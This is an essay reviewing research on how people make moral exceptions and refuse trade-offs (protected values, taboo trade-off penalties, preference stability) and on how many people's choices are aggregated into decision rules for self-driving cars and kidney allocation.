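The line-cutting stories suggest that people can judge exceptions by a rule's purpose, without adding up benefits. A line exists to serve people in the order they arrive. A customer who needs a new spoon has already had his turn, so letting him go straight to the counter doesn't defeat that purpose. Awad and colleagues suggest that buying a soda without waiting is probably unacceptable, even if it delays the line no more than a request for tap water. A model that counts only delays would treat the two alike. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related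 403-person experiment that varied the line's purpose separately from the delay and the person's need. In one story, someone had waited in line and received a rotten apple.

The same distinction matters for sacrificial dilemmas. Suppose a woman thinks the rule against killing protects people who would otherwise live. She refuses to push the man off the bridge, however many workers are on the track, but she would smother the baby in the cellar because the soldiers will kill it anyway. Her rule has an exception for victims who would die anyway, but none for saving more people. If an analyst gives her equal numbers of both kinds of dilemma, always with one death against five, a model that uses only the number of deaths will predict that she acts half the time. It will estimate that she considers killing one person about as bad as letting five die, although she never makes that trade-off.

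Researchers could look for such rules by varying the amounts and the purpose separately. For example, getting the spoon could take ten seconds, one minute or five minutes, and the soda buyer could be more or less thirsty. Someone who always allows the spoon and never the soda is probably applying a rule with an exception, while someone whose answers change as the delay or the thirst increases is probably weighing costs and benefits. The 25 stories in the line-cutting study change several things at once, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

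People may also weigh a rule's purpose against other considerations. Letting the diabetic customer go first defeats the purpose of the line, and the obvious justification is that his need matters more than a short delay. Even skipping the line for a spoon might become unacceptable if fetching it took an hour. The universalization formula compares total utilities, and the bargaining solution multiplies utilities. On this view, people who make principled exceptions are still weighing benefits, but they do so when choosing a policy instead of a single act. This resembles the moral theory called rule utilitarianism.

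This reply is convincing for the models that Levine and her co-authors propose, but not for a model that weighs only the effects of each act. Someone who weighs policies will change her mind about John when eight more people want the hook. His using it would still have exactly the same effects, so no set of weights on those effects can reproduce that change.

It also complicates the test of raising the number of lives saved. A woman might refuse to let a surgeon kill a patient for his organs because people would avoid hospitals if surgeons felt free to do this. Saving ten patients instead of five in this one case would hardly change her view of the policy, so she might refuse at every number and look like an absolutist. To check whether she is one, a researcher could tell her that no other surgeon will ever face the choice and nobody will learn of it, then ask her again.

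## Asking people whether they would ever trade, and asking them again

The most direct way to find out whether someone would ever make a trade-off is to ask. Psychologists have asked people whether any benefit could justify acts such as clearing an old forest, and they call a value "protected" when someone answers that none could. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) suggested that such answers express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about consequences. If so, researchers could use a survey to find side constraints without modeling choices.

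### How many people refuse, and what goes with refusing

In 1996, Lim and Baron gave students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States a list of 20 actions. For each one, the students said that they did not oppose it, would allow it only if the benefits were great enough, or would not allow it under any circumstances. The last answer, which counts as a protected value, made up 54.5% of responses, with no significant difference between the countries. In Singapore, 9% of students gave this answer for banning offensive art and 82% for exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. Lim and Baron had picked actions that were likely to provoke refusals, so the overall share can't be used to estimate how common protected values are.

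The students also said whether they agreed with statements about each action. Among students who opposed an action, the table compares the answers of those who would accept it for a great enough benefit with the answers of those who would never allow it.

| Statement | Opposed, but would trade | Would never allow it |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to own any investment in a company or government that does this | 51% | 84% |
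| It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it fine | 62% | 87% |
| People who say it is necessary are looking out for themselves | 60% | 85% |
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 50% | 36% |
| Anger when thinking about it (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Indifference to quantity is the most interesting of these signs because it fits a side constraint better than lexical priority. Someone who gives forests lexical priority over money would still rather lose one forest than two. However, the sign is too weak to classify individuals. More than a third of the protected answers came with the view that twice as many violations would be worse, compared with only half of the answers from students who would trade.

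### Anger at considering the trade

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied refusals to trade by looking at how a community reacts to people who do trade. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that comparing it with ordinary goods is itself an offence. They call exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values, such as one life and another, a tragic trade-off.

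In one experiment, they asked students from campus political groups about deals such as buying votes, human organs and adoption rights. Average outrage at these deals was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food or a lawyer's services. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by the taboo deals, which suggests that people learn from their communities which trades are off limits.

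In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. The researchers varied both his decision and how long he took to make it. The table shows the average outrage at what he did.

| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
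| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

When Robert saved Johnny, the outcome was the same however long he took to decide, but people condemned him more when he hesitated. A model that puts weight only on outcomes can't reproduce this. Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely considering a taboo trade contaminates the decision-maker. A weighted model could instead explain the result if readers take long deliberation as evidence that Robert gives a child's life too little weight.

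When Robert had to choose between two children who needed the same liver, people were less outraged if he decided slowly (an average of 3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). People who will not price a life in dollars may therefore be willing to weigh lives against lives. The footbridge case also involves weighing lives against lives, so evidence about money and lives does not show how people would judge it.

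### Counterexamples

Someone who says that no benefit could justify an action may not have thought of a large enough benefit. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, tested this in a series of small experiments. They first interviewed 50 students about 13 actions. On average, 57% of answers were protected, meaning that the student said no benefit could justify the action. This ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to imagine benefits that would make each action acceptable. They could do so for about half of their protected answers but withdrew only 10% of them.

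In a later experiment with 63 people, the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% when participants had to look for counterexamples. For comparison, the share went from 46% to 47% for actions they were not asked to reconsider. In another experiment, with 46 people, the overall share fell only from 57% to 54%, which could easily have been chance.

The written answers from the experiment with 63 people help explain why the effect was modest. People looked for counterexamples to 51 protected answers and found one for 33 of them, but gave up only 17 of those 33 answers. In the other 16 cases, they named a benefit great enough to justify the action and then repeated that no benefit could. Most of the counterexamples involved more of the same good, such as sacrificing some species to save others. Someone could accept that exchange and still refuse to sell a species for any amount of money,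 so naming such a benefit need not contradict what she meant.

Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When both programmes served values that a participant had protected, participants said that both cuts would be wrong in only 7% of cases, and called neither wrong in 66%. A value that people protect against money can therefore give way to another protected value. But participants said more often that such choices can always be avoided (23% of cases, against 12% when neither value was protected), so some may not have accepted that they had to choose.

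### Small risks and small amounts

People overrode their protected values much more often when harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms included the extinction of a wild plant. Participants had a protected value if they said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

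| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

The program asked participants to redo their answers if they rated a riskier option higher than a safer one. Any careless variation that remained could therefore only make participants look more cautious about larger risks, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 43% to 8%.

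As described earlier, a person with an absolute rule might have a risk threshold, ignoring tiny risks of breaking the rule but refusing large ones. In their last experiment, Baron and Leshner therefore also varied the number of times a harm would occur, from one to 125. They asked 52 people about harms such as the painful death of a dolphin in a net. Even for protected values, participants accepted a one-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. They became less willing as the number of occurrences rose, and this effect was not significantly smaller than for unprotected values. A risk threshold can't explain the effect by itself, because one violation would break the rule just as 125 would. The program again prevented participants from rating worse cases higher, so part of the effect may be artificial.

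Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest measuring how people trade off small harms and extrapolating to large ones. Suppose a woman accepts a one-in-10-million chance of a death to save a dollar. Extrapolation implies that she should accept a certain death for $10 million. But she may have treated the risk as zero, in which case her answer doesn't show how much money she would accept for a death. The extrapolation is valid only if she weighed the risk in proportion to its size, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept the result.

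### Two procedures with opposite results

How researchers ask about amounts can also change who looks like a rule-follower. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices*, Bartels and Medin (2007) gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but make some species downstream extinct.

Half the students read that opening the dam would destroy two species. These students said whether they would open it, then gave the largest loss they would accept to do so. The other half answered yes or no for losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. Bartels and Medin measured sensitivity to consequences as the largest loss a student accepted divided by the loss from doing nothing.

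Students who held more protected values about the resources in the dilemmas accepted smaller losses with the first procedure (a correlation of −0.57) but larger losses with the list of five questions (0.38). The researchers assigned the procedures to different groups, so this difference suggests that the format of the questions matters. It doesn't show anyone changing her answers, because each student saw only one procedure. The students stated their protected values after the dilemmas, so the format may have influenced those answers too.

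Bartels and Medin think the first procedure draws attention to whether one should do any harm, while the list implies that some trade is appropriate and draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to someone who is reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, once she decides to sell, insists on the best price because she values it so much. Bartels later found something similar when people judged harmful policies one at a time or side by side, as described earlier.

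Their measure has a flaw, which they mention in a footnote and credit Baron with pointing out. A student who says yes to all five questions gets the highest score, even though her answers never changed with the number of species. She may be counting species, or she may think people should always act to protect nature. A question about losing 25 species to save 20 would help distinguish the two, because someone who was counting would refuse.

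### Refusals that hold

Some refusals look sincere and stable. In Lim and Baron's survey, students with a protected value were only slightly more likely than those who would trade to approve of exaggerating their opposition (50% against 43%), and for several actions they were less likely to. Posturing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the refusals. In Baron and Leshner's experiments, people kept most of their protected answers after the search for counterexamples. When people could also choose milder answers, such as allowing exceptions in rare cases, 38% of responses still included the statement that the person could not imagine any acceptable case.

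In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental dilemmas and described the same outcomes as either gains or losses. The wording strongly affected participants with few protected values but made no difference to those with strong ones. This is evidence that protected values have a stability that ordinary preferences often lack. But participants with protected values also tended to prefer acting and to see acting as a duty. A duty to act, such as a duty to protect a forest, is not a side constraint, because it can conflict with another such duty, whereas a person can always obey a set of side constraints by doing nothing.

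Someone who says she would never make a trade, and later agrees to one, may have been sincere when she refused. If she drops an absolute rule after imagining that breaking it would lead to a cure for malaria, she may have discovered that she had a threshold, or she may have changed her mind. Neither implies that she had been weighing costs and benefits all along.

### A penalty for taboo trade-offs

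Refusals to trade make it hard to put numbers on values. As Baron and Leshner point out, if one respondent gives a forest infinite value, the average value is infinite whatever everyone else thinks. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values seem to act as if those values had infinite utility, but doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. However, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* that conventional linear choice models, which ignore moral costs and benefits, could mislead policymakers.

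Chorus and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo Trade-off Aversion*, proposed a compromise. They added a penalty to an ordinary logit model, so that an option's score becomes

V = Σ β_k x_k − τT.

Here x_k is the amount of attribute k, β_k is its weight, T is 1 if choosing the option means making a taboo trade-off and 0 otherwise, and τ is the size of the penalty. They collected choices to estimate the penalty and found it substantial and statistically significant.

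Suppose a road policy would lower drivers' taxes but cause more deaths. Each €100 of tax saved adds 1 to a respondent's score, each extra death subtracts 0.5, and the penalty subtracts 4. She will be evenly torn if the policy saves €450 and causes one extra death, or if it saves €900 and causes ten. Without the penalty, the savings would be €50 and €500. The penalty makes her much less sensitive to the number of deaths, which resembles the indifference to quantity in the surveys.

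But she will still accept the trade for a large enough tax cut, so the penalty represents reluctance rather than refusal. If someone rejects every taboo trade in the survey, the best estimate of her penalty grows without limit, as the weight did for the person who always saved humans over pets.

A single penalty for everybody can also give bad predictions. Suppose 30% of people reject every taboo trade, while the other 70% have no special aversion and accept a particular policy 80% of the time. Overall, 56% accept it, and giving everyone a penalty of about 1.1 reproduces that figure. If a bigger tax cut adds 3 to the score, the model predicts that 96% will accept, but the true figure is 69%. An analyst could fix this by adding a group who never accept, but would then have to assume that no benefit could ever persuade them.

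The penalty also applies only to the option a person chooses, but participants in Tetlock and colleagues' study objected when Robert hesitated, even if he chose to save Johnny. A complete account of taboo trade-offs would therefore have to cover deliberation as well.

### Asking the same question ten times

Most surveys ask each moral question once. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time. They tended to change their answers more often in cases they found difficult and were slow to answer.

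The logit rule predicts reversals of this kind. Someone with a 90% chance of choosing a particular patient each time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time. A strict rule should produce the same answer whenever it applies, apart from slips, but it may not settle the difficult cases. People can also reverse their answers because they have changed their minds. The order of the ten answers would help distinguish this from indecision, because five choices of one patient followed by five of the other look like a change of mind, while answers that go back and forth look like indecision.

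In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Participants disagreed about how much each fact about a patient should count. They described rules that simplified the decision and thresholds at which a difference began to matter, and some changed their minds.

A threshold of this sort can lead to choices that cannot be reproduced by any model that gives each patient a score. Suppose that when two patients' expected survival differs by more than five years, a woman gives the kidney to the one who would live longer, and otherwise she gives it to the one with more dependents.

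| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 14 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 1 |

A respondent chooses A over B and B over C, because the differences in years are too small to count. But she chooses C over A, because C would gain eight more years. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If a researcher asked each question only once, these choices could look like noise. If the respondent gave the same three answers in all ten sessions, a rule would be a much better explanation than noise.

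A weighted trade-off can produce the same choices as lexical priority when the numbers are small, but none can reproduce the choices this woman's rule produces, so repeated choices can be evidence for her rule. But they are not evidence for a constraint against killing, because nobody in these cases has to kill one patient to save the other.

### Reasons given before and after a choice

Explanations can depend on when someone asks for them, so asking people to explain themselves may be less of a shortcut than it seems. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners*, studied this in language models that have since been replaced. They wrote 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine and told each model either to reason before deciding or to decide and then give its reasons. Another language model sorted the reasons into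 16 types, eight of which the researchers classed as consequentialist and eight as deontological.

The score for each response was the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. Averaged over all the models, it was 0.05 when they reasoned before choosing and 0.23 when they explained their choice afterwards. An average of 0.05 means the two kinds of reasons were almost equally common in the earlier reasoning, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly deontological.

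The choices changed too. When the groups differed in size and the models reasoned first, they saved 79% of the extra lives they could have saved, compared with 64% when they decided first. The reasons may therefore differ partly because the models were explaining different decisions. Explanations given after the decision were also less closely related to the choices, which somewhat supports the suspicion that they were rationalizations.

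The labels also make rules hard to identify. The classification counts "favor humans" as deontological, although a model could favour humans by giving them a heavier weight. Models that more often cited the equal value of all lives, which also counts as deontological, tended to save the larger group more often. When a model declined to choose or gave its answer in the wrong format, the researchers asked again, up to ten times in all, so the data would omit any objection to choosing if the model eventually complied.

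These results don't show that people's explanations change in the same way. But people often fail to mention the distinction between means and side effects that seems to influence their judgments, so their interview answers may also be incomplete. Researchers can treat a stated rule as a prediction to test. If a participant says she always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents, they can ask her to choose between two patients, one of whom has one more dependent but forty fewer years to live, and ask again a week later.

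## One set of weights for many people

A hospital or a self-driving car needs one rule for choosing, even if the people it serves disagree. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues derived such a rule from Moral Machine answers in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They model how each visitor would choose, then let the models "vote" on new dilemmas. They intend the system as a last resort, for cases where a self-driving car can't avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

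### From 1.3 million models to one

The data were 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by 23 numbers, including a count of each character type, the total number of characters and whether they are crossing legally. They then estimate a separate list of weights, β, for each visitor. If β·x is the weighted sum for outcome x, the probability that the visitor prefers x to z is

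P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a curve much like the logit's. The next step averages the N visitors' weights,

β̄ = (β_1 + β_2 + … + β_N) / N,

because a car about to crash has no time to consult a million models. When it meets a new dilemma, it picks the option with the highest β̄·x.

Visitors made about 14 choices each on average, fewer than the number of weights. Some set of weights may therefore fit all of a visitor's choices perfectly, a problem called separation, which can make the estimates grow without limit. The paper describes no prior to keep them small. When the weights are averaged, a visitor whose weights are ten times as large has ten times the influence. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few and point to Richard Kim's hierarchical model as a remedy.

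The designers also prove two results about the averaged model, which describes an imaginary electorate whose members differ only by random noise around the same utilities. First, the option with the highest utility wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never hurts an option because some voters rank it higher. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designers don't have to choose between them. Second, under two of these rules, Borda count and Copeland, removing losing options never changes the winner in this electorate.

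The real visitors may vote differently from the imaginary electorate. Suppose 60% of them prefer option A by 2 points and 40% prefer option B by 4. Their average preference is for B by 0.4 points, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But if each visitor voted according to their own model, A would get about 59% of the votes.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote by the individual models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, they agreed 95.1% of the time. This is good evidence that averaging preserves most of what the individual models imply, though the comparison doesn't test whether those models describe the visitors correctly.

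### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton took up the treatment of minorities by averaging in 2023. A case with two groups shows why it is a concern. Suppose options differ on two features, and draw each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows how much each feature counts. Both arrows have the same length, a fraction a of people belong to the minority, and the angle between the arrows is θ. The averaged arrow then lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

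tan φ = a sin θ / (1 − a + a cos θ).

If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins φ/θ of the cases on which the groups disagree. The results for a minority of 20% are below.

| Angle between the groups' weights | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 19.6% |
| 90° | 15.6% |
| 150° | 6.0% |

The minority gets nearly its proportional share when the groups mostly agree, and much less when they are far apart. Under a simple majority vote, the minority would lose every dispute. Averaging lets it win some, but the result depends on both groups having equally large weights. In the earlier example with options A and B, a minority with larger weights prevailed.

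### Weights that only break ties

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, also combined many people's choices into one set of numbers, but they used the numbers only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer program looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

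To break the ties, 289 online participants compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each participant judged all 28 pairs. The researchers gave each patient type a score p, such that

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

This is the logit rule with the logarithm of p as the utility. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, the next type scored 0.24, and the old patient with both disadvantages scored 0.003.

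The scores show how reliably people chose one patient over another, not how much more they valued saving that patient. Noothigattu and colleagues make this criticism. For example, the scores of the seven other types add up to 0.48, so a program that maximized the total score would save one patient of the top type rather than one of each of the other seven.

Freedman and colleagues avoided this by giving lexical priority to the number of transplants and using the scores only to break ties, because participants had never compared groups of different sizes. In simulations, the program matched patients of the top type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made little difference, so the tie-breaking depended on how people ranked the patients and hardly at all on the size of the weights.

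Even so, a ranking can hide the objection that a fact should not count at all. Before the main survey, the researchers asked 100 other people which facts about patients should count. Of these, 80 mentioned age, but 10 listed it among the facts that should not count. A participant in the main survey who shared that objection would still have had to choose between patients who differed only in age.

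### A fifth who never agree

In an invented population, 20% of people would never agree to sacrifice one person to save r others, 40% agree when r is above 2, and 40% agree only when r is above 20. Researchers ask 200 people one question each, 50 at each of four values of r, and the answers happen to match the population exactly.

An analyst fits two logit curves. In the first, each life saved adds the same amount to the score for acting, which is −0.65 + 0.048r. The second uses the logarithm of the ratio r, so each doubling of r adds the same amount, and the score is −2.15 + 0.94 ln r.

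| People saved for each one killed | Would really agree | Constant value per life | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| 10 | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| 30 | 80% | 69% | 74% |
| 50 | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 80% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Both curves rise smoothly through the data. They miss by up to 11 percentage points, but with 50 people at each ratio, a standard test of fit would not reject either one. At 1,000 to 1, both predict that almost no one would refuse, with no sign of the fifth of the population who still would.

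Estimating a model for each person and then averaging, as in the voting system, creates a different problem. Let the two groups with thresholds score the act at r − 2 and r − 20. The refusers need a score too, so the analyst gives them r − K, where K is large enough to reproduce their refusals. The average score is

0.4(r − 2) + 0.4(r − 20) + 0.2(r − K) = r − 8.8 − 0.2K.

Refusals at ratios up to 50 fit any K above 50. If K is 51, the averaged rule acts when r is above 19. That threshold rises to about 209 if K is 1,000 and about 200,000 if K is a million. The refusers could have very little influence on the rule or almost all of it, depending on K, which their answers don't determine. A majority vote would avoid this because it counts only whether each person agrees, and it would act above 20 to 1.

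### Sorting people into types

A latent-class model assumes that a population contains a few types of people and estimates the size of each type along with its preferences. The types are "latent" because nobody says which one they belong to. If π_k is the share of people in type k, the probability of one person's series of answers is

P(answers) = Σ π_k P_k(answer 1) P_k(answer 2) ….

Suppose each of the 200 people in the invented population now answers all four questions. The first curve in the table predicts that about three of them (1.5%) will always refuse, but 40 do. A model with three types would recover the three patterns and their shares: 40% always agree, 40% agree only at 30 and 50, and 20% always refuse.

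It could not do this with one answer per person, because it needs to see which answers go together.

Careless answers make the types harder to tell apart. Suppose people slip 5% of the time, and a woman refuses at 5, 10 and 30 but agrees at 50. She may be a refuser who slipped at 50 or someone with a threshold of 20 who slipped at 30. Each explanation requires one slip, but the second type is twice as common, so under the model she has a one-in-three chance of being a refuser. More questions would help, but people also change their answers to hard cases, so researchers shouldn't treat every inconsistency as a slip.

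Nor can a latent-class model show that the 40 refusers would refuse at every ratio. They may all have thresholds of 60.

### Types of car commuter in the Netherlands

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) uses latent classes to represent moral disagreement. It analyses 1,584 choices by 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies that would raise or lower car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. Chorus and his co-authors had already used data from this experiment to study taboo trade-offs.

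The table shows the three types they found. The last column shows how closely each type's ranking of the policies matches the ranking based on all three types, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Type | Share of people | Main concern | Match with combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Financially-driven" | 14% | Lower car tax | 0.69 |
| "Want-it-all's" | 65% | All four, especially fewer injuries | 0.97 |
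| "Efficient" | 22% | Less travel time | 0.76 |

The combined ranking is very close to the majority's. Martinho and colleagues calculate it by multiplying each type's utility for a policy by that type's share and adding the results. Because each type's utility is a weighted sum, the total is also a weighted sum, so this method averages the three sets of weights they found into one.

Unsurprisingly, then, the types hardly affected decisions. The combined model ranked the 16 policies in the same order as an ordinary model with one set of weights, and the two models chose differently in only 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies. The researchers take these 85 cases as a sign that an artificial decision-maker should represent moral disagreement. The types are more useful for describing who disagrees with whom, information that is lost in an average.

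The analysis also would not have identified anyone with an absolute rule, because it gives every type finite weights. The usual statistical criterion favoured at least four types, but Martinho and colleagues stopped at three because more would have been hard to interpret. Stopping there could easily have hidden a small group of people who refuse to make trade-offs. The researchers suggest trying taboo penalties and lexical choice in later models.

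### An automated vehicle's weights from 89 people

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) returned to a single set of weights for everybody in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands, most of them students, and kept the data of 87. Each person saw 24 choices between two actions by an automated vehicle, with the option of no action. The descriptions covered six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the vehicle's action and environmental damage.

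The resulting decision rule has two stages. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the vehicle chooses the less harmful one regardless of any other factor. Otherwise it adds up weights for the six attributes, using one set for severe harms and another for mild ones.

The first stage is lexical priority, but the researchers built it in instead of estimating it. They never offered participants a choice between severe and minor harm, because a pilot study with ten participants had led them to expect that physical harm would outweigh everything else. The main experiment therefore can't show how many people would always avoid the severe harm, or what might persuade the others to accept it.

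The estimated weights for severe harms are puzzling. Moving from a serious injury to a death lowers an action's score by 1.15, while moving from a lawful action to a severe violation lowers it by 1.87. All else equal, the model therefore scores killing someone lawfully higher than seriously injuring someone through a severe violation of the law. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, and only 13% said this of legality. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, so these weights may be unreliable. After Gros and colleagues removed some of the overlapping terms, the model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing.

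Participants also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. When asked which attributes should never count, 23% named environmental damage, 21% legality and 12% the victim's stage of life. The estimated function gives weight to all three, so the rule meant to represent everyone includes attributes that some participants think a vehicle should never consider.

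Participants chose no action in only 3.4% of cases, which means few of them objected to choosing. But the model uses one set of weights for everybody, so it can't show whether any of them refused certain trade-offs altogether. Gros and colleagues recommend latent classes as a next step.

### Is it fair to average a refusal?

The best argument for averaging is practical. Designers of self-driving cars must decide in advance what a car should do when its brakes have failed and it will hit someone whether or not it swerves. A rule based on many people's answers is easier to defend than one engineer's opinion.

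Averaging also reduces noise, because the errors people make when they misread a question or click carelessly partly cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and his co-authors that combining many people's moral views could have this effect. The remaining errors shrink further when people answer more questions. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants made up to 100 comparisons, and models of their individual preferences predicted about 90% of their choices.

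Respecting a refusal does not require giving it a veto. If the 20% who refuse in the invented population could block any sacrifice, a thousand people would die to spare one, against the wishes of the other 80%. The refusers might accept being outvoted, because a person can believe that she must never kill an innocent person and still think that a public authority should follow the majority.

These are good reasons for not letting the refusers decide, but they don't justify changing what the refusers said. Averaging cancels noise when people make random errors around a common view, but a constraint isn't a mistaken estimate of how many lives would justify a killing. When the analyst gives the refusers a K of 1,000, the averaged rule counts them as willing to kill one person to save 1,001, although they said that no number would be enough. They would lose a vote, but the result would still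 show that 20% of people were opposed.

Smeele and colleagues describe a similar problem in health care, where treating a particular patient may reduce the total benefit but respect her right to care. If an analyst gives that right a numerical weight and averages it with everyone else's preferences, a large enough benefit to other patients will always outweigh it.

The distortion may not change the decision. At 1,000 to 1, a majority vote and both fitted curves would favour acting. But officials who read that 99% of people support a sacrifice have little reason to look for an alternative. If they knew that a fifth of people reject it at any ratio, they might pay more for a plan that kills nobody.

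Designers could instead keep constraints separate from weights. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding ethical or legal principles to their system over time and using the averaged model only where those principles don't settle the matter. The kidney program works similarly, since no patient's score can reduce the number of transplants. Someone would still have to decide which constraints to adopt. In the invented population, only one person in five would support a rule against ever sacrificing anyone.
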